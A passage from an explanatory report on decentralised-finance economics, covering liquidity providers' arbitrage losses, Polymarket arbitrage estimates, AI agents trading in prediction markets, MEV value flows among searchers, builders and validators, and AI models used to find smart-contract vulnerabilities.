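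Nezlobin and Tassy (2025), in *Loss-Versus-Rebalancing under Deterministic and Generalized Block-Times*, derive the average loss for a blockchain with evenly spaced blocks:

loss per block ≈ ℓ × σ_b² ÷ (2 + 1.7164 × γ ÷ σ_b)

Here ℓ measures how much liquidity the pool has, and σ_b is the volatility over one block. The width of the band of prices in which arbitrage doesn't pay is γ, about twice the pool's fee, because the price can drift by the fee in either direction. At a daily volatility of 5%, the formula gives these losses for a constant-product pool:

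| Pool fee | Time between blocks | Share of the fee-free loss | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 100% | 11.4% |
| 0.05% | 12 seconds | 41% | 4.6% |
| 0.05% | 2 seconds | 22% | 2.5% |
| 0.30% | 12 seconds | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.30% | 2 seconds | 4% | 0.5% |

Faster blocks reduce LPs' losses to arbitrageurs only if the pool charges a trading fee. Without a fee, halving the time between blocks halves the loss per block but doubles the number of blocks, so the total loss stays the same. Nezlobin and Tassy find that LPs lose up to 17.4% less when blocks are evenly spaced than when they arrive at random, as they did on Ethereum before 2022.

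With real prices, shorter block times reduce arbitrage losses less than the formula predicts. Fritsch and Canidio (2024), in *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity*, replayed six months of prices from Binance, the largest crypto exchange, at different block times. Cutting the block time from 12 seconds to 0.1 seconds reduced arbitrage losses by 20% to 70%, depending on the token pair. For a pool with a 0.05% fee, the formula predicts a reduction of about 86%. One likely reason for the gap is that the formula assumes prices move smoothly, whereas real prices sometimes jump, and a jump costs the pool the same however short the block is.

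### When the outside market is shallow

All these formulas assume that the arbitrageur can sell any amount of ETH elsewhere without moving the price. Schlegel (2025), in *Arbitrage with bounded liquidity*, objects that this overstates arbitrageurs' profits. If the outside market also works like a constant-product pool and is r times as liquid, the rate becomes

σ² ÷ 8 × (1 − 1 ÷ r)

The correction is 10% when the outside market is ten times as liquid and 50% when it is only twice as liquid. The LPs' benchmark shrinks along with the arbitrageurs' profit, because an LP who rebalanced on the outside market would also move the price.

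The objection matters most for obscure tokens, where a DEX pool may be a large part of the market. Schlegel says his model fits the biggest pairs less well, because so much of Binance's liquidity in them sits at the best price. Most studies of LPs' profits examine those pairs, so the correction probably doesn't change their results much.

### Do fees cover the loss?

Milionis and colleagues studied Uniswap v2's ETH–USDC pool, which was worth between $100 million and $300 million, from August 2021 to July 2022. LPs in the pool lost 6.2% over the year, almost entirely because the price of ETH fell. Movements in that price accounted for 99.991% of the variance in their returns. Fees exceeded loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR) by 8.2% of the pool's value a year, so the pool made money from market making.

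Fritsch and Canidio found less favorable results for the newer Uniswap v3 pools. They took a hypothetical deposit that covered every price from January 2022 to December 2023 and calculated its fees from actual trades. To simulate its losses, they assumed that an arbitrageur would bring the pool's price into line with Binance's in every block where that was profitable. In the ETH–USDC pool with a 0.05% fee, the most heavily traded for most of the period, fees covered about 80% of the losses. Fees were also lower than losses in most of the other large v3 pools, though a few broke even. Pools for less popular tokens did better, with fees about 50% above losses for LINK and MATIC. In the v2 pools, fees were about three times the losses in 2023.

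The simulation leaves out gas fees, so it counts some trades that no arbitrageur would have made. Canidio also works for CoW Protocol and has proposed, with the paper's other author, a pool design meant to prevent these losses. Neither point explains why v2 did so much better than v3 under the same method, even where both charged 0.30%. Canidio and the co-author suggest that v3 lets active LPs move their liquidity to wherever it earns most, which leaves less of the fee income for passive LPs.

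In *Not All LPs Are Equal*, Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Uniswap Labs and Columbia University measured part of that effect in large Uniswap pools on Ethereum, Arbitrum and Base from February to November 2025. They valued each trade at Binance's price 15 seconds later, a measure called a markout, and included fees. They separated out active liquidity, which they defined as liquidity added and withdrawn within 20 seconds. In the extreme case, an LP sees a large swap in the mempool, adds liquidity just before it and withdraws just after, collecting most of the fee with little time for the price to move.

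In the same ETH–USDC pool with a 0.05% fee, LPs as a whole lost 1.15 basis points of the amount traded, while passive LPs lost 1.51. Trading volume over those ten months was $46.8 billion. These figures imply that active LPs took part in little more than 1% of this volume and gained about $1.6 million before gas, while passive LPs lost about $7 million. On Arbitrum and Base, which have faster blocks, the gap between the two loss rates was usually close to zero.

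Passive LPs made money in some pools. In Ethereum's v2 pools, they gained about 9.3 basis points of the amount traded, and they also profited in some v3 pools with a 0.30% fee. For many pools, the margin of error includes both a profit and a loss. As a check, Sadeghi and colleagues calculated the result for an imaginary passive LP from the pool's price history alone, and for most pools the two estimates agreed within the margin of error.

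These results also suggest that active LPs are not the main reason for the difference between v2 and v3. In the v3 ETH–USDC pool with a 0.30% fee, removing active liquidity changes the result by 0.16 basis points, while the gap to the v2 pool with the same fee is about 10 basis points. But an LP who adjusts a position every hour would count as passive under the 20-second rule, so competition from these slower LPs could still explain part of the gap.

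### Pools that professionals keep up to date

Several designs are meant to reduce arbitrage losses while leaving LPs passive. Some raise the fee when prices are volatile, and others execute a batch of trades at one price. Ko and Jeong propose making only part of the pool available for trading in each block. If half of the example pool were available, arbitrageurs would need many blocks to correct the jump to 2,200, and their total profit would fall from 4,765 to about 3,180 USDC. However, the pool's holdings would stay out of line with the market for longer.

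Proprietary AMMs, or propAMMs, give up on passive liquidity altogether. A single operator supplies the tokens and keeps changing the price, without waiting for a trade. Solmaz and colleagues compared them with ordinary AMMs on Solana, Base and Monad, another fast blockchain, over the year to August 2026. On Solana alone, their data cover 449 million propAMM trades and 144 million AMM trades between SOL and USDC. They valued each trade at the price on the Bybit exchange two seconds later:

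| Blockchain | PropAMM operators (basis points) | Passive LPs (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Solana | +0.37 | −0.22 |
| Base | +1.19 | −0.62 |
| Monad | +1.69 | −2.06 |

These figures exclude the operators' own costs, but a price update is cheap. On Solana, an update uses less than a twentieth of the computation that a swap does.

Solmaz and colleagues also decoded the program of Tessera, the largest propAMM on Base. Anyone can send Tessera an order, but it refuses some addresses and offers worse prices to traders who seem likely to be better informed, for example because they pay a high fee to go first. When a propAMM and an ordinary pool quote different prices, an arbitrageur can buy from one and sell to the other, and the pool with the outdated price usually bears the loss.

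Part of the operators' profit comes from misleading quotes. Tessera tends to lower its fee at the end of a block, when the software that routes users' trades reads its prices, and to raise it again at the start of the next. Only 39% of trades received the price quoted at the end of the previous block, and the average trade got a price 1.08 basis points worse.

Even so, ordinary users seem to get a better deal on propAMMs. Solmaz and colleagues used trades made while the outside price was steady as a proxy for retail trading. These trades cost 0.26 basis points on Solana's propAMMs and 2.59 on its AMMs. They made up 32% of propAMM volume but only 9% of AMM volume. Passive LPs earn well on such trades but get few of them, and most of their remaining volume comes from traders acting on a price that has just moved.

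### Who still provides liquidity passively

Nobody has established who the passive LPs are. Sadeghi and colleagues classify addresses by how long their liquidity stays, so a hobbyist who deposited tokens years ago and a fund that adjusts its range every hour both count as passive. By that definition, passive LPs supply nearly all the liquidity in the v2 and v3 pools. But in three v4 pools on Arbitrum and Base, active liquidity handled between 42% and 84% of the volume.

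Fritsch and Canidio ask why people keep depositing in pools that lose money. Some LPs may have good reasons to knowingly accept a small loss, but the loss is also very hard to notice. Suppose that arbitrageurs take 4.6% of a deposit a year, as in the table for a 0.05% fee, and that fees return 80% of it. The LP then loses about 0.9% a year. In the v2 pool that Milionis and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of LPs' yearly returns was 42%, so an LP who looked only at the balance would need thousands of years to distinguish the loss from bad luck. An LP who compared the balance with a rebalancing portfolio would need about a year of data.

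At a loss of 0.9% a year, a deposit would take about 75 years to halve, whereas the agent with circular preferences lost half its wealth in 23 rounds of trades. An LP with a narrow price range would lose a larger share of its deposit each year, about 9% if the range let it provide the same liquidity with a tenth of the capital.

Competition from propAMMs hasn't clearly driven passive LPs out either. On Solana, propAMMs handled about three times as much SOL–USDC volume as AMMs at both the start and the end of the year, while trading on both fell by more than two thirds. But propAMMs' share grew on Base, from 2.4% to 10.9% of ETH–USDC volume, and on Monad. On Ethereum, v2 still held about 70% as much liquidity as v3 in 2024, three years after v3 had replaced it as the main version, and LPs who had left their tokens in v2 were in the more profitable pools.

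## Are incoherent probabilities in prediction markets exploited?

An AMM pool loses money because its price is out of date, which doesn't mean its LPs' probabilities are inconsistent. Prediction markets are a more direct test of whether traders exploit incoherent probabilities. A prediction market token pays $1 if a specified event happens, so people read its price as the event's probability. If the prices of all the possible outcomes don't add up to $1, a trader can buy or sell the full set for a guaranteed profit. Decision theorists call this a Dutch book, although here it is made against a whole market rather than one person.

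Most of the evidence comes from Polymarket, a prediction market on the Polygon blockchain. Polymarket is only partly permissionless because the company decides which markets to open and its servers match buyers with sellers, although programs on the blockchain hold the money and tokens.

### How Polymarket's tokens work

Each Polymarket market is based on a yes-or-no question. A user can "split" 100 pUSD, a dollar token that Polymarket backs with USDC, into 100 YES tokens and 100 NO tokens. The user can also "merge" 100 of each back into 100 pUSD. According to Polymarket's *Manage Positions*, each winning token can be redeemed for 1 pUSD after the event, and losing tokens are worth nothing.

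A YES token and a NO token are together always worth a dollar, so a YES price of 0.60 implies a NO price of 0.40. Someone who bids 0.60 for YES can trade with someone who bids 0.40 for NO even if neither owns a token yet, because the exchange can turn their combined dollar into one token of each. This keeps the two prices consistent. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) checked 308 million order-book messages from one week in May 2026 and found 20 mismatches between YES and NO, all apparently caused by faults in the data feed.

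Prices can become inconsistent more easily when an event has several outcomes, because each outcome has its own order book. Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and that YES costs 0.30 on A, 0.35 on B and 0.30 on C. Buying all three costs 0.95 and returns 1, so the profit is 0.05 whatever happens. If YES on A cost 0.40 instead, the three prices would add up to 1.05, and a trader would buy the three NO tokens. These would cost 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, or 1.95 in total, and two of them would pay 1 each, so the profit would again be 0.05.

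These profits are certain only if exactly one outcome pays. Polymarket settles markets through UMA, a system in which anyone can propose a result and holders of UMA's token vote on disputes. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* points out that UMA could resolve every outcome to NO, or several to YES, so authorised accounts can correct the result. An event can also have more than one winner. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi both won the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, but Polymarket's rules allowed only one of the two outcomes to pay.

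### Converting NO tokens before the event

The trader who buys all three YES tokens for 0.95 has to wait for the result. Polymarket gives holders of NO tokens a faster way out, because NO on A plus NO on B always pays the same as one dollar plus YES on C:

| Outcome | NO on A | NO on B | Both NO tokens | One dollar plus YES on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

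One NO token on each of m outcomes pays the same as m − 1 dollars plus one YES token on each of the other outcomes. A program called the NegRisk Adapter lets traders exchange the NO tokens for the dollars and YES tokens at any time before the market resolves.

If YES tokens on outcomes A, B and C trade at $0.40, $0.35 and $0.30, a trader can buy NO on A and NO on B for a total of $1.25 and convert them into $1 and a YES token on C. Selling that token for $0.30 leaves a profit of $0.05 within seconds, ignoring fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

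The Adapter does not work in the other direction. If YES on A, B and C trades at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.30, a dollar plus YES on C costs 1.30, while NO on A and NO on B would together sell for 1.35. No program will exchange the dollar and YES token for the two NO tokens, so the trader has to buy all three YES tokens and hold them until settlement. Gebele and colleagues therefore distinguish arbitrage that pays only at settlement from arbitrage that the protocol lets traders execute immediately.

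Polymarket may already be closing this gap. It is moving to new contracts, called Protocol V2, and the data company Dune lists "horizontal" splits and merges of whole events among the contracts' functions. If a horizontal merge turns a full set of YES tokens into a dollar, traders who buy an underpriced set would no longer have to tie up their money until the event resolves.

### The $40 million estimate

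Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. They grouped each address's purchases and sales within about an hour and calculated the profit it had locked in:

| What the trader combined | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| YES and NO on the same question | $10.6 million |
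| Several outcomes of one event | $29.0 million |
| Outcomes of two logically linked markets | $0.1 million |

Buying NO tokens on several outcomes of one event earned the most, $17.3 million. The most profitable address made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, and the top ten addresses made about a fifth of the total.

Linked markets are harder to find because the link depends on what the questions mean. For example, one market was on who would win the US popular vote, and another was on whether the winner of the popular vote would become president. Saguillo and colleagues gave pairs of markets to a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 and asked which combinations of answers were possible. They treated a pair as linked if the model listed fewer combinations than two unrelated markets would allow.

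Among 46,360 pairs of markets about the US election, the model flagged 1,576 as linked. An automatic check reduced these to 374, of which only 13 passed a manual check. The model often confused the popular vote with the electoral college, or Senate races with House races. With 32 billion parameters, it was small even for 2025, and current models would probably do much better. Traders in 2024 may therefore have made little profit from linked markets because they could not find the links, rather than because the prices were consistent.

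### The $1.1 million estimate

Gebele and colleagues count only profits they can tie to a specific way of collecting them. They use three sets of data:

- 51 events from Polymarket's early years, when it used AMM pools, with about 53,000 trades.
- 259 million order-book trades in 32,702 events listed up to the end of 2025.
- Complete order books for a sample of hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026.

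Traders made an estimated total profit of $1.12 million from the two sets of trades. They made $1.086 million by converting NO tokens before settlement and $32,283 by holding full sets to the end.

Most of the conversion profit is less certain than the total suggests. Only $205,531 came from turning a full set of NO tokens straight into cash. In other conversions, traders also received YES tokens, and the estimate uses an assumed price for any they did not sell within about five minutes. Gebele and colleagues exclude $381,748 that three addresses made in seven minutes on 12 December 2025. They suspect the owners were moving money among themselves, because prices were close to 50 cents just before and after.

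In the order books from 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which YES tokens were too cheap, so a profit existed but nobody could collect it early. They found only 36 in which NO tokens were too cheap and the Adapter could convert them. The two numbers were similar in the early pools, which had no Adapter. This contrast shows that the Adapter matters, but it may not explain the whole change, because the early markets were also much smaller.

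Of the 624 violation episodes in the duration analysis, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. The shorter ones lasted a median of 16 seconds when YES was too cheap and 8 seconds when NO was too cheap, but the second figure is based on only five episodes.

Ten addresses made about three quarters of the conversion profit. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about $0.08 by early 2026. This suggests growing competition, although changes in the markets could also have caused the fall.

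### Why the totals differ

The smaller estimate, by Gebele and colleagues, covers a longer period. When they include only markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025, their total falls to $291,424. Saguillo and colleagues estimate $29.0 million for the same year and the same kind of event, about a hundred times as much.

| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
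| YES and NO on the same question | Included | Excluded |
| Time allowed between purchases | About an hour | Ten seconds before a conversion, or ten minutes for a full set |
| Sets with an unlikely outcome missing | Included | Excluded |
| Evidence that the trader locked in the profit | Purchases and sales by one address | A conversion or a complete set |

An hour is long enough for ordinary trading to look like arbitrage. A trader may buy YES at $0.45 and then, after its price has risen, buy NO at $0.50. The pair costs $0.95 and pays $1, but the prices were consistent at every moment and the trader could have lost money in between. A market maker who bids $0.49 for YES and $0.49 for NO, and later finds a seller for each, also gets $1 for $0.98. The $0.02 profit compensates the market maker for waiting and taking risk. Such trades probably account for most of the $10.6 million from YES and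 NO on the same question, because prices in the two order books are rarely inconsistent.

Leaving out an unlikely outcome has a similar effect. If three of four outcomes cost 0.96 together and the fourth costs 0.02, buying the three is a good bet, but the buyer loses the whole 0.96 if the fourth happens.

The stricter method better measures how much traders earn from inconsistent prices, though it misses anyone who assembles a set slowly. Both estimates are small compared with the more than $3.7 billion that people traded on Polymarket during the 2024 elections. The larger estimate is about 1% of that volume, and the smaller one for the same year is less than 0.01%.

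### When correcting the price isn't worth the wait

Inconsistent prices can persist even if every trader has noticed them. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, NO cost about 0.96. A buyer would earn 4.2%, but only by locking up the money for most of the year. They therefore write the price as

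price = probability × D

where D is the value today of a dollar that arrives at settlement. To estimate D, they looked at markets in which one side had stayed above 0.90 for at least a week without a later reversal. Buyers of these near-certain tokens earned an average of 3.1% to 6.9% a year, depending on which of the highest prices the estimate used. Some of that return may reflect remaining doubt about the outcome, or fear that UMA would settle the market wrongly.

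The same discount applies to a full set of YES tokens. If arbitrageurs want 4.4% a year, the middle estimate, the YES prices for an event a year away can add up to as little as 0.96 before the set is worth buying. The upper limit is 1, because the Adapter pays out at once when the sum goes higher. Without the Adapter, traders would also have to wait for the payout on NO tokens, and the YES prices of three outcomes could add up to about 1.08. With it, they have to wait only when YES is too cheap, which may be why nearly all the violations in the 2026 order books were of that kind.

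Platforms can narrow the range by paying traders to hold their positions, as Polymarket now does in selected markets with a 4% annual reward. Fees widen the range. Saguillo and colleagues could ignore fees because Polymarket charged nothing per trade at the time, but it now charges traders who accept an existing order in every category except geopolitics.

### Incoherent prices from coherent traders

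The three YES prices of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.30 could also come from people whose own probabilities are perfectly consistent. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl each sell one token at the price they consider fair:

| Seller | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | YES on A at 0.30 |
| Ben | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 | YES on B at 0.35 |
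| Carl | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | YES on C at 0.30 |

Each row of probabilities adds up to 1. An arbitrageur who buys all three tokens makes 0.05, and the sellers as a group are certain to lose it. But no individual seller is certain to lose. If A happens, Ana loses 0.70 while Ben gains 0.35 and Carl gains 0.30.

Conversely, a trader whose own probabilities add up to 0.95 cannot be Dutch-booked if they trade only one of the outcomes. Finding incoherent individuals would mean looking for addresses that sold a full set too cheaply at about the same time. The public ledger would allow this, but both arbitrage studies track the addresses that profited, not the ones that sold to them.

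### AI agents in prediction markets

Neither study identifies language models among the arbitrageurs. Saguillo and colleagues describe some of the most active accounts as bot-like, but a simple program can detect that three prices sum to 0.95 by adding them. Language models could help more with linked markets, where arbitrageurs have to understand the questions.

There is better evidence of AI agents losing money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange that requires an account, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger versions. Each of the six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money.

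The same models traded on Polymarket from 9 February and lost an average of only 1.1%. If weaker protections led to larger losses, the models should have lost more on Polymarket than on Kalshi. However, they could choose any market on Polymarket but only from a fixed list on Kalshi. They also made only 481 trades on Polymarket, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi, and one model never traded on Polymarket. The average loss per trade was also smaller on Polymarket, at about $1.40 compared with about $4.90 on Kalshi.

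Zhang and colleagues link the results mainly to the accuracy of each model's first prediction and to whether it bought more when it was right. Doing more research made no clear difference. The instructions included suggestions to bet on outcomes or trade on price movements, but nothing about buying full sets. The agents also made decisions 15 to 45 minutes apart, so they would have missed any violation that lasted 16 seconds, though not those that lasted an hour.

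Some of the agents' trades on Kalshi look like Dutch books. To leave a position there, a trader buys the opposite side, and the exchange pays $1 for the pair. If an agent bought YES at $0.50 and left when it could sell for only $0.48, it would have to buy NO at $0.52. It would then have paid $1.02 for a guaranteed $1. About 70% to 80% of the models' early exits lost money this way. These trades look the same whether the agent sensibly cut its losses after new information arrived or merely changed its mind and paid to end up back where it started.

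*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes Raven-Agent, which was designed to limit such losses and traded on a live Polymarket account. It uses a language model for forecasts, but fixed rules choose the trades, set their size and enforce risk limits that the model cannot override. *Beyond Forecasting* favours rules over large-scale training because every experiment on a live market costs real money and may take days to produce a result.

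## Who extracts the money, and how strong is the competition among them?

The usual estimate is that sandwich bots on Ethereum keep about 5% of what they take from traders. EigenPhi's corrected figures for early 2026 imply a slightly lower share, with about $50,000 of profit on $1.4 million of victims' losses. The bots pay most of the rest to block builders for their place in the block, and the builders pass much of that on to validators.

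### Where each dollar goes

In the earlier example of a sandwich attack at 1% tolerance, the attacker gained 202 USDC, or 140 after pool fees. Gas cost a little over 1 USDC more. Suppose two searchers see the victim's order. If one offers a builder $50 to place its trades around the victim's, the other can offer $60 and still make about $79. Neither can see the other's bid, so each has to offer most of its expected profit to have a good chance of winning.

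Builders then bid against each other to have the validator choose their block. If a builder's block is worth 1 ETH and the best rival can pay only 0.9 ETH, the builder can win by bidding slightly more than 0.9 ETH and keep almost 0.1 ETH. Between the start of 2024 and mid-2026, validators received $1.36 billion from blocks and builders kept $404 million, according to *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026). Builders therefore kept about 23% of the combined total, before any rebates to the searchers and wallets that supplied the transactions.

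If the searcher in the example keeps 5% of its 140 USDC and the builder keeps the average share, each dollar of the attacker's 202 divides like this:

| Recipient | Cents |
|---|---|
| Liquidity providers, through pool fees | 31 |
| Gas | 1 |
| Searcher | 3 |
| Block builder | 15 |
| Validator | 50 |

The split between builder and validator can be very different in a single block. In March 2026, someone using the website of the lending platform Aave swapped $50 million for tokens worth about $35,000. The order left prices so far out of line that a searcher paid $34 million to trade right after it, as Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026) describe in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I*. Titan, the largest builder, recorded a surplus of about the same amount. A builder can keep such a payment only if no rival can offer the validator a comparable block.

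Validators did much better out of a theft on 18 November 2026. Attackers took $3.42 million in about eight minutes from sBOLD, a savings product run by the asset manager K3 Capital. One bot copied the original theft and withdrew $1.91 million. Radar Digital's *Ethereum*, a news report on the theft, says competing bots paid builders about $1.78 million for priority, while the original thief's two wallets received about $520,000. According to K3, the builders passed almost all of the money they were paid on to validators.

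### Builders and their exclusive deals

Rated's *PBS Landscape*, a tracking page, listed 16 active builders in a mid-2026 snapshot of about a day's blocks. Titan built 50.57% of them, BuilderNet 29.90% and Quasar 15.50%. The standard measure of such concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

HHI = 50.57² + 29.90² + 15.50² + … ≈ 3,695

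On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of n equal firms scores 10,000 ÷ n. Block building is about as concentrated as a market with 2.7 equal firms. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Titan's share of the money is even larger. Rosenmayr and Samadi estimate that it takes 80% to 85% of builder surplus, which is what builders keep after paying validators. An index based on surplus would therefore be at least 6,400.

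The main reason is exclusive deals between searchers and builders. If every builder has the same transaction, they can all add its fee to their bids, and the fee goes to the validator through the auction. A transaction that only one builder has makes that builder's block worth more than the others. The builder keeps the difference and can return part of it to the searcher as a rebate. The searcher also reveals its strategy to fewer people and can ask for services that the ordinary auction doesn't offer, such as trades that execute only under certain conditions.

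These deals are private, but fee payments can show signs of them. Titan builds about half of all blocks, so a searcher that sends its trades to every builder should pay about half of its fees in Titan's blocks. Rosenmayr and Samadi examined the seven addresses that paid the most in priority fees over 30 days in spring 2026. Four seemed to send only to Titan. A fifth seemed to send only to a small builder called bobTheBuilder, and the same team may run both.

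Greenfield, the investment firm that published this research, has a stake in Titan's parent company. Rosenmayr and Samadi argue that Titan's position is open to challenge because searchers can leave whenever another builder serves them better. In mid-2025, for example, a builder called beaverbuild had about 40% of the market, the same as Titan. After it moved its business to BuilderNet, a network whose operators share transactions, most of its large suppliers stopped favouring it, and several now prefer Titan.

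But the amount Titan keeps for every dollar it pays validators has also risen, from about 30 cents in mid-2025 to more than 80 cents a year later. Most other builders keep roughly 20 cents. Unless rebates account for nearly all of the increase, Titan's rivals have become less able to match its blocks.

### A few searchers do most of the extracting

One operator, known as jaredfromsubway.eth, carried out roughly 70% of Ethereum's sandwich attacks in the year to October 2025. The security firm Blockaid gives the same share in its report on the bot, *The Predator Becomes the Prey*. A 70% share alone adds 4,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, for sandwich attacks.

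Arbitrage between Ethereum's DEXs and centralised exchanges such as Binance, the trade behind LVR, is less concentrated. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) identified 7.2 million of these trades by 19 searchers between August 2023 and March 2025, and estimated that the searchers extracted $233.8 million, or about $32 a trade. Only the DEX half of each trade is public, so they valued it at Binance's price at the moment when that searcher's trades were typically most profitable. For the trading firm Wintermute, that was 1.5 seconds after the scheduled block time. The estimate is an upper bound because it ignores the effect of the searcher's own trade on Binance's price.

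| Searcher | Revenue | Paid to builders | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4 million | $47.1 million | $24.3 million | 34% |
| SCP | $71.1 million | $57.4 million | $13.7 million | 19% |
| "Kayle" | $28.3 million | $16.0 million | $12.3 million | 43% |
| "Shen" | $18.1 million | $6.3 million | $11.8 million | 65% |
| Fifteen others | $44.9 million | $16.9 million | $28.1 million | 63% |

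The names in quotation marks are nicknames for unidentified operators. Over the whole period, the top three took about 73% of the revenue, and the HHI was about 2,120. By early 2025 their share was around 90%, which would put the HHI at about 2,700 at least, even if they had split that share equally.

The two largest searchers, SCP and Wintermute, kept smaller shares of their revenue than most of the others, partly because they were paying builders they owned. SCP owned beaverbuild, and Wintermute owned rsync. When its own builder produced the block, each searcher paid that builder nearly 90% of the revenue from its trades. Beaverbuild kept $66.7 million over the period, about six times what SCP kept from arbitrage in the same blocks.

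Another searcher, "Graves", earned $173,000 in revenue but paid builders $353,000, almost all of it to Titan. According to the ledger, its typical trade lost money. The losses may be real, or Titan may have privately returned part of the payments.

The ranking has changed a lot since then. By spring 2026, Wintermute and an unidentified newcomer whose address starts with 0xbdb3 were paying 83% of the priority fees in this kind of arbitrage. SCP had stayed with BuilderNet, and its share had fallen to roughly 5% by early 2026.

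### What concentration says about selection

If traders and bots face strong selection, competitors should soon displace a searcher that bids badly. The market can still be concentrated, because the best searcher may win nearly every auction but have to bid away nearly all of its profit to do so. But wide margins in a concentrated market would suggest that something keeps competitors out.

Sandwiching looks more like the first case. In spring 2026, a rival bot began paying about 20% of all sandwich fees. Within four weeks, jaredfromsubway was paying roughly three times as much in fees per dollar traded, and Rosenmayr and Samadi suspect a fee war. Smaller sandwich bots enter and leave the market quickly. But jaredfromsubway holds a large stock of tokens, which gives it economies of scale that most newcomers lack.

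The barriers are higher in arbitrage with centralised exchanges, where a searcher needs capital, fast connections and the low trading fees that exchanges give their biggest customers. Wu and colleagues estimate that the 19 searchers together kept at most about 39% of their revenue. Rosenmayr and Samadi, relying on earlier Greenfield research, put the average margin at about 10%, rising to 30% for the largest opportunities. The smaller searchers usually had the widest margins, often because they traded obscure tokens with larger price gaps, yet many of them left. Of the 23 searchers active before October 2024, only 11 remained by early 2025. Access to builders could explain which searchers survived at least as well as skill could.

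No searcher regularly dominates arbitrage that involves only DEXs. Capital is less of a barrier to these trades because anyone can finance them with a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within one transaction.

High fees don't always mean more searchers are competing. In July 2025, Base replaced the single two-second auction in each block with ten 200-millisecond auctions. Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, compared 3,032 searcher addresses with 8,053 other addresses that had been similarly active. They estimate that the change cut searchers' priority fees by 0.187 gwei per unit of gas, or 59% of the earlier average. They divide a winning fee into a floor, which barely depends on the auction's length, and a competitive premium, which shrinks when the auction is shorter. In their model, the premium comes from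 uncertainty about which rivals will arrive before the auction closes.

None of this directly measures the pressure on victims. The trader in the example loses about 200 USDC whether one bot or fifty bid for the order, because even a monopolist would push the price to the minimum the trader signed. When two sandwich bots bid against each other, money moves from the bots to builders and validators, and the victim gets nothing back. A better measure would be the share of vulnerable orders that bots don't attack, which can't be determined from market shares.

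### The biggest sandwich bot loses $7.5 million

On 20 June 2026, an attacker took about $7.5 million from jaredfromsubway itself. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) describes a trap that took weeks to prepare. The attacker created counterfeit tokens and fake pools that looked like profitable trades, and let the bot make small, real profits on some of them. To make these trades, the bot gave the attacker's programs permission to spend its genuine tokens. Some of those permissions stayed open, and the attacker later used them all at once to take the tokens.

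A second security firm, CertiK, also puts the loss at about $7.5 million in its *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*. Rosenmayr and Samadi put it at more than $15 million, which matches a claim by a social media account that The Block considers a likely impersonator.

At the rate implied by the corrected figures for early 2026, Ethereum's sandwich bots would together need about 12 years to earn $7.5 million. Nothing suggests that the bot's preferences were inconsistent. It reliably took trades that looked profitable, so the attacker could predict its behavior, but it misidentified what it was trading. Blockaid warns that market makers and other firms with automated strategies run the same risk, though it sells software to prevent such losses.

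### AI systems that find exploitable contracts

The sBOLD thieves exploited an error in a program, and AI models can now find some errors of that kind. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had found vulnerabilities worth a combined $4.6 million in simulation. According to CyberInsider, the models succeeded on 19 of 34 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended.

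AI agents also searched 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. GPT-5's simulated takings were $3,694, against computing costs of about $3,476, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*. That is about $1.22 per contract, and it left a profit of only about $218. Halving the computing costs would have raised the profit to nearly $2,000, and developers have since released much stronger models.

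Cheaper searches would put more pressure on projects with faulty programs and on their depositors, but they would not increase the losses from a careless slippage setting. Defenders can use the same models. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes AI agents as an additional line of defence, because costly exploits remain common despite professional audits. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 541 real exploits from nine blockchains to test whether agents can repair contracts as well as attack them. A project can search its own code for flaws before it accepts deposits, when an attacker would have nothing to steal.

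## What protects traders where no regulator does?

Most of the protection comes from companies that want traders' orders. Some hide orders from the public mempool, and others take a signed request and let professionals compete to fill it. Both methods make an ordinary sandwich attack much harder, but the trader has to trust whoever sees the order first.

### Private connections

A wallet connects to a blockchain through an RPC endpoint, a server that accepts signed transactions. An ordinary endpoint sends them to the public mempool. A private endpoint, such as Flashbots Protect or MEV Blocker, sends them to block builders instead, so bots watching the mempool don't see a swap until it is in a finished block. Users can switch by changing one web address in their wallet's settings, or the wallet's developer can make the choice for them.

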